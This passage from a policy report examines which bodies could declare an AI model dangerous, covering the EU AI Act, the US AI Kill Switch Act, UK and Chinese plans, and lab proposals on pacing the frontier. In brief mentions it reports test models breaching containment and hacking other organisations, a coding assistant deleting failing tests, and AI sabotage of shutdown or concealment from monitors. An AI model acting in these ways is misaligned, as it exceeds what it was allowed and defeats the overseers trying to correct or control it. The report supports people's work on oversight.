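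Government testers tend to have access to models rather than company records. The UK's AI Security Institute has mainly tested models, often before release and with the developer's voluntary cooperation. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluators also work this way, sending requests to a model from outside the company. They can see what a model does without relying on the developer's word, but they learn little about how fast its successors are improving. METR had Anthropic's records but not its unreleased models. A body ruling on the speed of AI research would want both. The AI Security Institute also helps fund METR, so their opinions are not wholly independent.

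### Findings that bind nobody

Anthropic has not agreed to treat METR's determinations as final, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a threshold has been crossed. METR considered a crossing plausible but did not rule that it had happened. Its view did not oblige them to reopen the August ruling, add a safeguard or slow any training. "Plausible" is close to the "could not rule out" finding that led Anthropic to protect Claude Opus 4, but in that case the company was applying its own rule.

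Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response to each assessment, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The gravest would go to a government body as a last resort. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have to reply to METR in public but would still make the decision itself.

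Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. She doubts that safety standards can develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The threshold for AI research is more precise than most, but METR's best evidence on it is still hidden from the people who would have to accept a ruling.

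Requiring a company to act on METR's findings would also change what METR gets to see. If a training pause had depended on the November assessment, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to decline METR's requests, and the terms allowed it to. Amodei has since proposed a law requiring companies to admit evaluators, which could take away the option to decline.

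## Laws and bills that let a public authority declare an AI danger

Anthropic was free to disregard METR's view that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold, but a public authority can make findings that are legally binding on a company. The European Union already has a law that allows this for AI. In the United States and Britain, the closest equivalents are still drafts.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

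The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model acquires this status if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

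"High impact capabilities" is too vague for a developer to apply alone. The Act therefore presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate this figure as follows:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 9.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 8 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold, and about 1.08 × 10^25 to train on 9 trillion, which is over it.

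A developer knows these numbers before training begins, so the lag can be close to zero. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which holds the evidence. Famine analysts cannot shift the burden this way when an army keeps them out.

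But the computing power used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. Two years later, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using a quarter as many, and the presumption wouldn't apply. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or by designating a model that falls below it. When it designates a model, it considers factors such as the model's size, training data and number of users. The law firm CMS writes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the Act seems to let the Commission designate a model it hasn't evaluated. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

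The presumption also covers so many models that the status is weak evidence of danger. Leading developers passed 10^25 operations years ago, so GPT-6 Astra is in the same category as much weaker models. In practice the status is an easily issued first alert that obliges a developer to look for dangers without establishing that any exist.

### The scientific panel's alert

A *qualified alert* is closer to a finding about a particular model. It comes from a panel of 60 independent experts that the European Commission appointed in June 2026. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel can send one when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

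The scientific panel can approve an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A third of the members can also ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to demand documents from a developer, but the Office may refuse.

An alert allows but doesn't require the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model, request changes or designate it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can require access to the model and its source code during an evaluation. The panel needs only a reason for suspicion, so it can issue an alert early without claiming proof.

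The panel is fairly well protected against conflicts of interest, because most members are academics and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interests. One weakness is that the AI Office can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. An expert who had voted for an alert might then test the same model and have some reason to confirm their original suspicion. The AI Office could avoid this by choosing evaluators who had not voted.

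### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

It then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the companies had to report every instance in which a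 model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

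The Commission has used its power to ask questions, but it doesn't appear to have announced any designation of its own by early December, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires. The panel has announced no qualified alert.

The dispute so far is about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it applies to incidents during testing. CMS notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the model attacked a real company, although the developers never intended that. If the Commission loses that argument, the EU will have little power over a model in the months before release, when its developer may be the only one who knows it is dangerous.

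### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, the company offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this leaves out powerful models used only inside a company. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps close that gap.

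To issue an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

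The second is about as clear as a legal criterion can be, but the fourth is extremely broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and AI systems often do things like that. So a Secretary who wanted to issue an order could probably find an incident to justify it.

The criterion is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers only incidents that have already happened. OpenAI's ruling that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity would not have met it, because the ruling concerned what the model could do. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue about how to treat a model that escapes from one, as they are doing in Europe.

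The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of those two could veto an order, and the bill does not require advice from AI experts outside government.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary could order the company to suspend particular users, cut off all users, stop the system from running or shut it down. The bill also asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or restoring an earlier version. This range of options matters because hospitals or power companies may depend on the system.

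The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Defying an order could bring a fine of $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than that from the system might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the system down. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

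The bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. The Secretary might therefore not hear about an emergency for two weeks, which could undermine the rest of the bill.

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as in committee at the end of August. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Acting before an incident

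With the support of 11 MPs, Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister act on a risk alone. According to TechRound, the Secretary of State could turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. Operators would get notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court, and they would have to take part in emergency exercises.

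This would cover a dangerous model before it did any harm, even an unreleased one. It would also depend much more on the minister's judgement, because a risk is easier to dispute than ten deaths. The government had not approved the amendment by May 2026, and amendments from backbench MPs seldom become law without government support.

Anthropic drafted a confidential bill and was circulating it in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it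 called "not precise enough". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published broader principles for legislation in November.

| | Finding required | Who makes it | When a court can step in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | European Commission | After the decision | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | After the order | In committee in August 2026 |
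| UK amendment | Catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | On a challenge by the operator | No government approval by May 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Before any block | Under revision |

The American drafts differ most in who bears the cost of waiting for a judge. Suppose a court needs ten days to rule, a needless shutdown costs $50 million a day, and a dangerous model left running does $450 million of harm a day. If there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, the average cost is $350 million if the government shuts it down first and $1.35 billion if it waits for the court. If the chance is only 5%, those costs are $475 million and $225 million. The government should be able to act first when failing to stop a dangerous model would be very costly and the evidence is reasonably good.

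The "imminent" standard could also be hard to meet. A model that can hack into power stations may be dangerous for months before anyone uses it to do so, and the government might not learn of an attack until it had begun. The difficulty would depend largely on whether a judge had to find that a catastrophe was likely or only that there was a real chance of one. Government lawyers might easily prove a 20% risk but be unable to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

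Anthropic has an interest in making blocks difficult, since it would be subject to them. That doesn't make a high standard wrong, because it also protects companies from a government that wants to punish them for criticizing it.

### China's emergency plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. That overstates what China has, because the detail comes from non-binding guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. These guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

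They follow the four phases of China's general emergency law. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest how each could apply to catastrophic AI risks:

1. *Prevention and preparedness*: developers set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them.
2. *Monitoring and early warning*: developers and regulators test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests or models copying themselves.
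3. *Response and rescue*: companies restrict or suspend a dangerous model and report to the authorities.
4. *Recovery and reconstruction*: investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and companies revise their policies.

A declaration would come between the second phase and the third. The guidelines' severity levels could help an official decide how serious an incident is, but they don't establish whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require safety frameworks for that purpose. Few Chinese developers have prepared for such a requirement. In a survey the paper cites, only three of 13 had published results of their risk evaluations.

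Chinese regulators have also acted without a formal declaration. When OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. They moved fast, but there was no published threshold that would have let companies predict the restrictions.

Governments tend to treat AI incidents as cyber incidents, a point The Strategist makes about Australia but that applies well beyond it. Cyber incidents involve damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, and a chatbot that teaches someone to make a biological weapon damages none of these. The British amendment belongs to a cybersecurity bill, and the Kill Switch Act relies on a cybersecurity agency, so both could give the decision to people with the wrong expertise.

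### Reports and audits in three states

US state laws require AI companies to disclose safety practices and incidents, but they don't create a body that can declare an AI danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and other critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Its penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

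Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The state is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An incident report describes an event, while a milestone is a level of ability, and either can occur without the other. The Hugging Face break-in came before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical, and Astra reached that level in controlled tests, not through an accident. Companies also write incident reports themselves, and no official has to rule on what a report means. The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets its own reporting deadlines and provides that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This protection encourages companies to report early, which they might not do if each report counted as a declaration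 of danger.

Reports are still useful evidence. Ten reports of small incidents in a month could persuade an agency to test a model it would not otherwise have tested.

California requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company that declares a threshold crossed now has a legal duty to apply the safeguards it promised. This gives it more reason to write vague thresholds or conclude that a model falls just short. Illinois's audits might counteract this if auditors examine how the company reached its conclusions, but they would help less if auditors only check that it completed the steps in its own framework.

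### Minister, agency, court or panel

A minister can act within hours, and voters or a legislature can hold the minister responsible. But ministers rarely have the expertise to judge a model, so they rely on whoever briefs them. They also have the most opportunity to abuse the power. A minister could threaten a company with a shutdown to win an unrelated concession, or spare a national champion that deserved to be shut down.

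Agencies can employ specialists and gain experience with each case. The AI Office sent its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about ten weeks after its powers began, which is quick for a regulator but slow for an emergency. Its officials are less directly accountable to voters than a minister is, though companies can challenge their decisions in court.

Judges are harder to pressure, and they hear both sides and give reasons for their rulings. They can issue temporary orders in days if someone brings them a case, but they are much worse at noticing a danger that nobody has brought to them. Few judges know much about AI, though the Ardagh review suggests that outsiders can rule well after hearing specialists argue.

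An expert panel is probably the best judge of what a model can do, but not of whether to switch off a service that millions of people use. The EU's arrangement reflects this by having experts raise the alarm and officials decide, but it also allows officials to ignore the experts.

All the proposals do more to correct false declarations than missed ones. A company that receives an order can appeal, but the Kill Switch Act gives no comparable right to a scientist, a rival or a member of the public who thinks the Secretary should have issued an order. The EU panel's alert comes closest to a remedy for missed declarations, and it would be stronger if the Commission had to publish a reply within a fixed time.

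### Orders that outlive the emergency

General emergency powers often stay in use longer than intended. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents went on renewing it for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

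Requiring a different body to approve any renewal of an emergency declaration is a stronger check. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Parliamentary approval can still become a formality. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years.

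The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared emergency powers across countries. They found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. This surprised them, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. A comparison of countries can't establish that explanation, because countries with strong emergency powers differ from others in many other ways. Emergency powers also mostly affect whole populations, whereas an AI order would affect a company with excellent lawyers and a lot of money at stake.

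Orders under the Kill Switch Act, as drafted, have no end date. A company must petition the Secretary within 48 hours and the court within 60 days. If it repaired its system in the fourth month, the bill would give it no procedure for having the order lifted. Having orders lapse after 30 days unless a court extended them would solve this and still let the Secretary act on the first day.

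## Proposals for a shared standard or referee

The bills in Congress would leave the decision to an official or a court. Between June and November 2026, leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed an alternative. Their proposals for shared rules on the most capable models ranged from an industry-funded regulator to a limit with no body to enforce it.

### A referee modelled on Wall Street's

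In a plan published on X on 14 July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for the United States to create an AI Standards Body before AGI arrives, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. He thinks AGI is probably only a few years away. AI companies would pay for the body, which would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the models became too dangerous.

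His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. The law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join, and their fees provide most of FINRA's income. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of the rules, inspects FINRA, and hears appeals against its penalties.

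A similar AI body could hire specialists and buy computing power without waiting for Congress to fund it, but it might go easy on the companies paying for it.

It's unclear from FINRA's record whether industry money has that effect. In 2009 a review committee set up by FINRA's board found that FINRA had failed to properly investigate Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, despite receiving credible warnings about him from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. But the SEC, a government agency, was no quicker to stop him, even though its staff had suspected him since 1997.

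The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found a subtler bias in FINRA's system for settling disputes between brokers and their customers. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were about 40% more likely to be selected than those who favoured customers, even though a computer generated the candidate lists at random. Each side can strike names from the list, and brokerage firms know the arbitrators better because they have more cases. This bias comes from experience with the system, so public funding wouldn't remove it. AI companies would also know an evaluator's staff and methods far better than anyone arguing against them.

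Industry funding could be more dangerous in AI than in brokerage because there are so few AI companies. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would provide 20% of the budget, whereas few brokerage firms could hurt FINRA by leaving. A compulsory levy would stop a developer from threatening to withdraw its money, but staff could still be influenced by the hope of a job at one of the five.

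The body's power to slow the industry could also face legal obstacles. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. An AI body might likewise need an agency to confirm its most serious rulings, which would add to the lag. Rivals that agree to slow down may also be breaking competition law.

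FINRA is also an imperfect model for judging milestones. It mostly decides whether a firm broke a rule, for example by misleading a customer. The body Hassabis proposes would have to decide how dangerous a new product is before anyone has used it, which is closer to what a drug regulator does.

### Evaluation without a veto

OpenAI published a plan for a federal system six weeks before Hassabis did. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the US Commerce Department, as the evaluator. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them before public release. CAISI would assess what each model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes.

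CAISI couldn't block a release. The developer would make the decision and publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine developers periodically. They would look first at progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and at powerful models that companies use only internally. These assessments would fill a gap in Hassabis's pre-release vetting, because a model can be dangerous long before its developer tries to release it.

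OpenAI's plan separates the determination from the response more completely than most. CAISI couldn't stop a launch, so it would have little reason to soften a finding to avoid stopping one. But a developer could publish its disagreement with a finding of serious danger and release the model anyway. The plan relies on transparency and legal liability to discourage this.

Khan (2026) examined the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that the plan's main obligations depend on things that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and CAISI would have to develop one with the companies it was measuring. The plan doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. It also doesn't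 set the threshold at which a developer would have to submit a model. The certified assessors would have to be recruited and trained from scratch.

Definitions like these can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and Khan notes that the definition of which incidents count was still unsettled four years later.

Her most practical objection concerns the deadline. Suppose CAISI has 45 days to evaluate a model, each evaluation takes 30 days, and it has enough staff for one at a time. If three developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes on days 30, 60 and 90, so two of the three models can go on sale before it has finished testing them. This could happen without collusion, since developers often release models within weeks of each other.

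The opposite rule, that nobody may release a model until CAISI has finished, would let a slow or hostile agency block a product by doing nothing. A compromise would limit any release after the deadline to a few thousand vetted customers until the results came in.

Khan also questions the need for a private industry of assessors. She suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government staff might do the work sooner and more independently. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan worries that if Congress cancelled the state laws first and CAISI took three years to become ready, there would be no working rules in between.

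OpenAI could fairly defend the missing test methods by saying that a first draft has to leave details for later, and its plan does describe CAISI taking on responsibilities gradually. The same argument is weaker for replacing state laws, because Congress could postpone that step until CAISI was ready.

### Limits with no number

OpenAI's next proposal was much less detailed. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Altman and Brockman suggested tracking progress with perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Jared Kaplan has since criticised.

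Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also gave no timetable, but it did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

A limit that rises as safeguards improve still restrains developers if someone else decides when the safeguards are good enough, so Downes goes too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But Altman and Brockman did not include an outside judge. If OpenAI could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient, the limit would work much like its existing safety framework.

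Measuring AI "relative to people" creates a further problem. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Altman saying that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. Suppose the rule allows a model to be 20% better than the best human teams at some set of tasks. If the teams may use last year's AI, each new model raises the limit for the next one, and the limit never stops anybody. If they have to work unaided, the limit hardly moves. A declaring body would need to know whether the teams may use AI.

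### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his principles for legislation earlier the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five:

1. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access that employees have, as METR began to do at Anthropic.
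4. A waiting period would limit how soon a much stronger model could help build the next one.
5. The government would pace progress by blocking models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under a defined administrative process, the government could stop internal training or a release if either posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". This is the biggest difference from OpenAI's June plan. Parekh (2026) observes in *AI* that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the government could act even without an imminent danger, which Anthropic's leaked bill would have required.

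Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that using the power will require contested judgement calls, given the current science of risk assessment. He still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies weighing the risks of their own products.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could check such a cap largely by counting chips and hours, without deciding how dangerous a model is. Amodei considered a cap in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. The choice is partly between the cap's ease of use and the thresholds' more direct focus on danger. The cap looks better the less confident people are that a declaring body can measure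 danger.

### Who would rule that a model is much stronger?

The fourth principle proposes a wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could be used to improve future frontier models. A "qualified agency" could lengthen the wait substantially, but the sentence that proposes the wait doesn't say who would decide whether a model is significantly more capable.

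That ruling would need a point of comparison. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 180 on a capability index and a rival company's best scores 170. The rival then trains a model that scores 178, much stronger than its previous one but still weaker than the industry's best. If the agency compares each model with the same company's previous best, the rival has to wait while it is catching up, which protects the leader. If the agency compares every model with the industry's best instead, only a company that surpasses it has to wait.

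Developers could also avoid triggering the rule by improving their models in small steps. If an increase of five points counts as significant, a company whose model scores 180 could train models scoring 183, 186 and 189, each only three points above the last. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. The model scoring 186 would then trigger the rule because it is six points above the starting model.

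Even when the threshold is a clear number, someone has to test whether a model has reached it. As GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, a developer that wanted to avoid the wait could choose a weaker test setup, so the agency should use the strongest one available.

The agency could avoid many of these disputes by presuming that every new frontier model is significantly stronger unless its developer shows otherwise. A false declaration would lose the company some research time, but the wait itself wouldn't stop it from selling the model. Under the cost rule, a body should require little proof before imposing such a mild response.

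Someone would also have to rule on whether a company had observed the waiting period. Evaluators inside the company could probably spot a research team openly using the new model, but they would need guidance on less direct cases. For example, engineers might use the model to fix security flaws in software that the research team relies on, and the team would then work faster.

Lifland's estimates of the delay from a mandatory wait depend heavily on the definition. He projects that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if the wait applied only to large jumps.

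Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said the period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models those are. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer woefully small and supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits would add 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Lifland expects the 14-day rule to postpone his two milestones by about two and four weeks.

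Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's best safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Anthropic's own practices are still far from good enough, and that by racing to stay ahead, the company pushes others to race too. He also thinks Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

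If Mowshowitz is right, even an honest referee could fail by enforcing too low a standard. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up, but argues that a leader has more influence over everyone else's safety practices. He also points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those sacrifices are some evidence of sincerity, but they don't show that the standard is high enough.

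### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. A start-up with fifty employees can't afford the hundred compliance staff that a large developer can.

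The charge has some merit. Khan compares the tests and audits in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that start-ups would reach just as they tried to enter the frontier. OpenAI answers that the rules would apply only to the most capable systems, but it hasn't set the threshold or decided who would pay for compliance. Its plan to override state laws would also free the company from rules it found harder to influence.

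The charge fits Amodei's plan less well, because he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The effect of the waiting period on competitors depends on the definition. If the agency compared new models with the industry's best, the wait would restrain the leading company. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was in the lead.

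Sacks would instead rely on product liability to discipline AI companies, without any system of approvals, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. One advantage is that nobody has to declare that a milestone has been crossed. A court decides whether a company is responsible after its product has harmed someone, with far more evidence than a regulator has before a release.

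Liability works badly when the harm could exceed the company's value. Suppose releasing a model would earn $50 billion but carries a 2% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the release isn't worth the risk to society. But if the company is worth $500 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is only $10 billion and it has a financial reason to go ahead. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation.

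Critics on the other side share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, objects to his comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Karpf argues that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. If Congress enacted the November plan, its power to block training would answer much of that objection.

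Companies can also control oversight without capturing a regulator, by policing themselves. In September, six AI companies and Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is voluntary according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

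A proposal that helps its author may still be good, so it is more useful to check how the rules get written and changed. Khan points out that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know the most. She recommends the normal process for binding US rules, which requires an agency to publish a draft, take comments from anyone and give reasons for the final version. This would delay changes to a criterion, perhaps by months, but rivals and safety groups would at least learn of a change that suits a company before it took effect.

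### International options

A US referee would have no authority over a Chinese developer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

The UN already has an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over the objections of the United States. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research in an annual report that is supposed to be relevant to policy without making policy recommendations.

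The panel can only inform. It has no power to inspect models, and a yearly report would be too slow to warn about most new ones. Its broad membership could still help a future declaring body. If experts from China, the United States and thirty other countries agreed on how to test for a dangerous ability, a government that disliked a result would find it harder to dismiss the method as foreign.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, goes further. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on things AI must never do or be used for, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away.

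Enforcing red lines would require determining whether each had been crossed, and the method would depend on the line. One suggested line would bar AI from controlling nuclear weapons. To find a breach, inspectors would have to learn how a government runs its arsenal, which few governments would allow. Another would bar systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Testers could look for that ability in a laboratory if the developer gave them the model. An agreement could therefore need separate bodies for separate lines.

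Britain, which took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in December 2026, has proposed a compact among the group's members. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could agree on common criteria with far fewer negotiators than the UN. But its declarations aren't legally binding and it has no permanent staff. Unless the members created or borrowed a technical body, a compact could only commit governments to standards, and each government would judge its own companies.

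The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each side would at least hear about an incident before the other had reached a conclusion about it, though the two would still have no shared way to decide what it means.

### The missing criterion

| Proposal | Who would rule | When it would apply | What a ruling could do |
|---|---|---|---|
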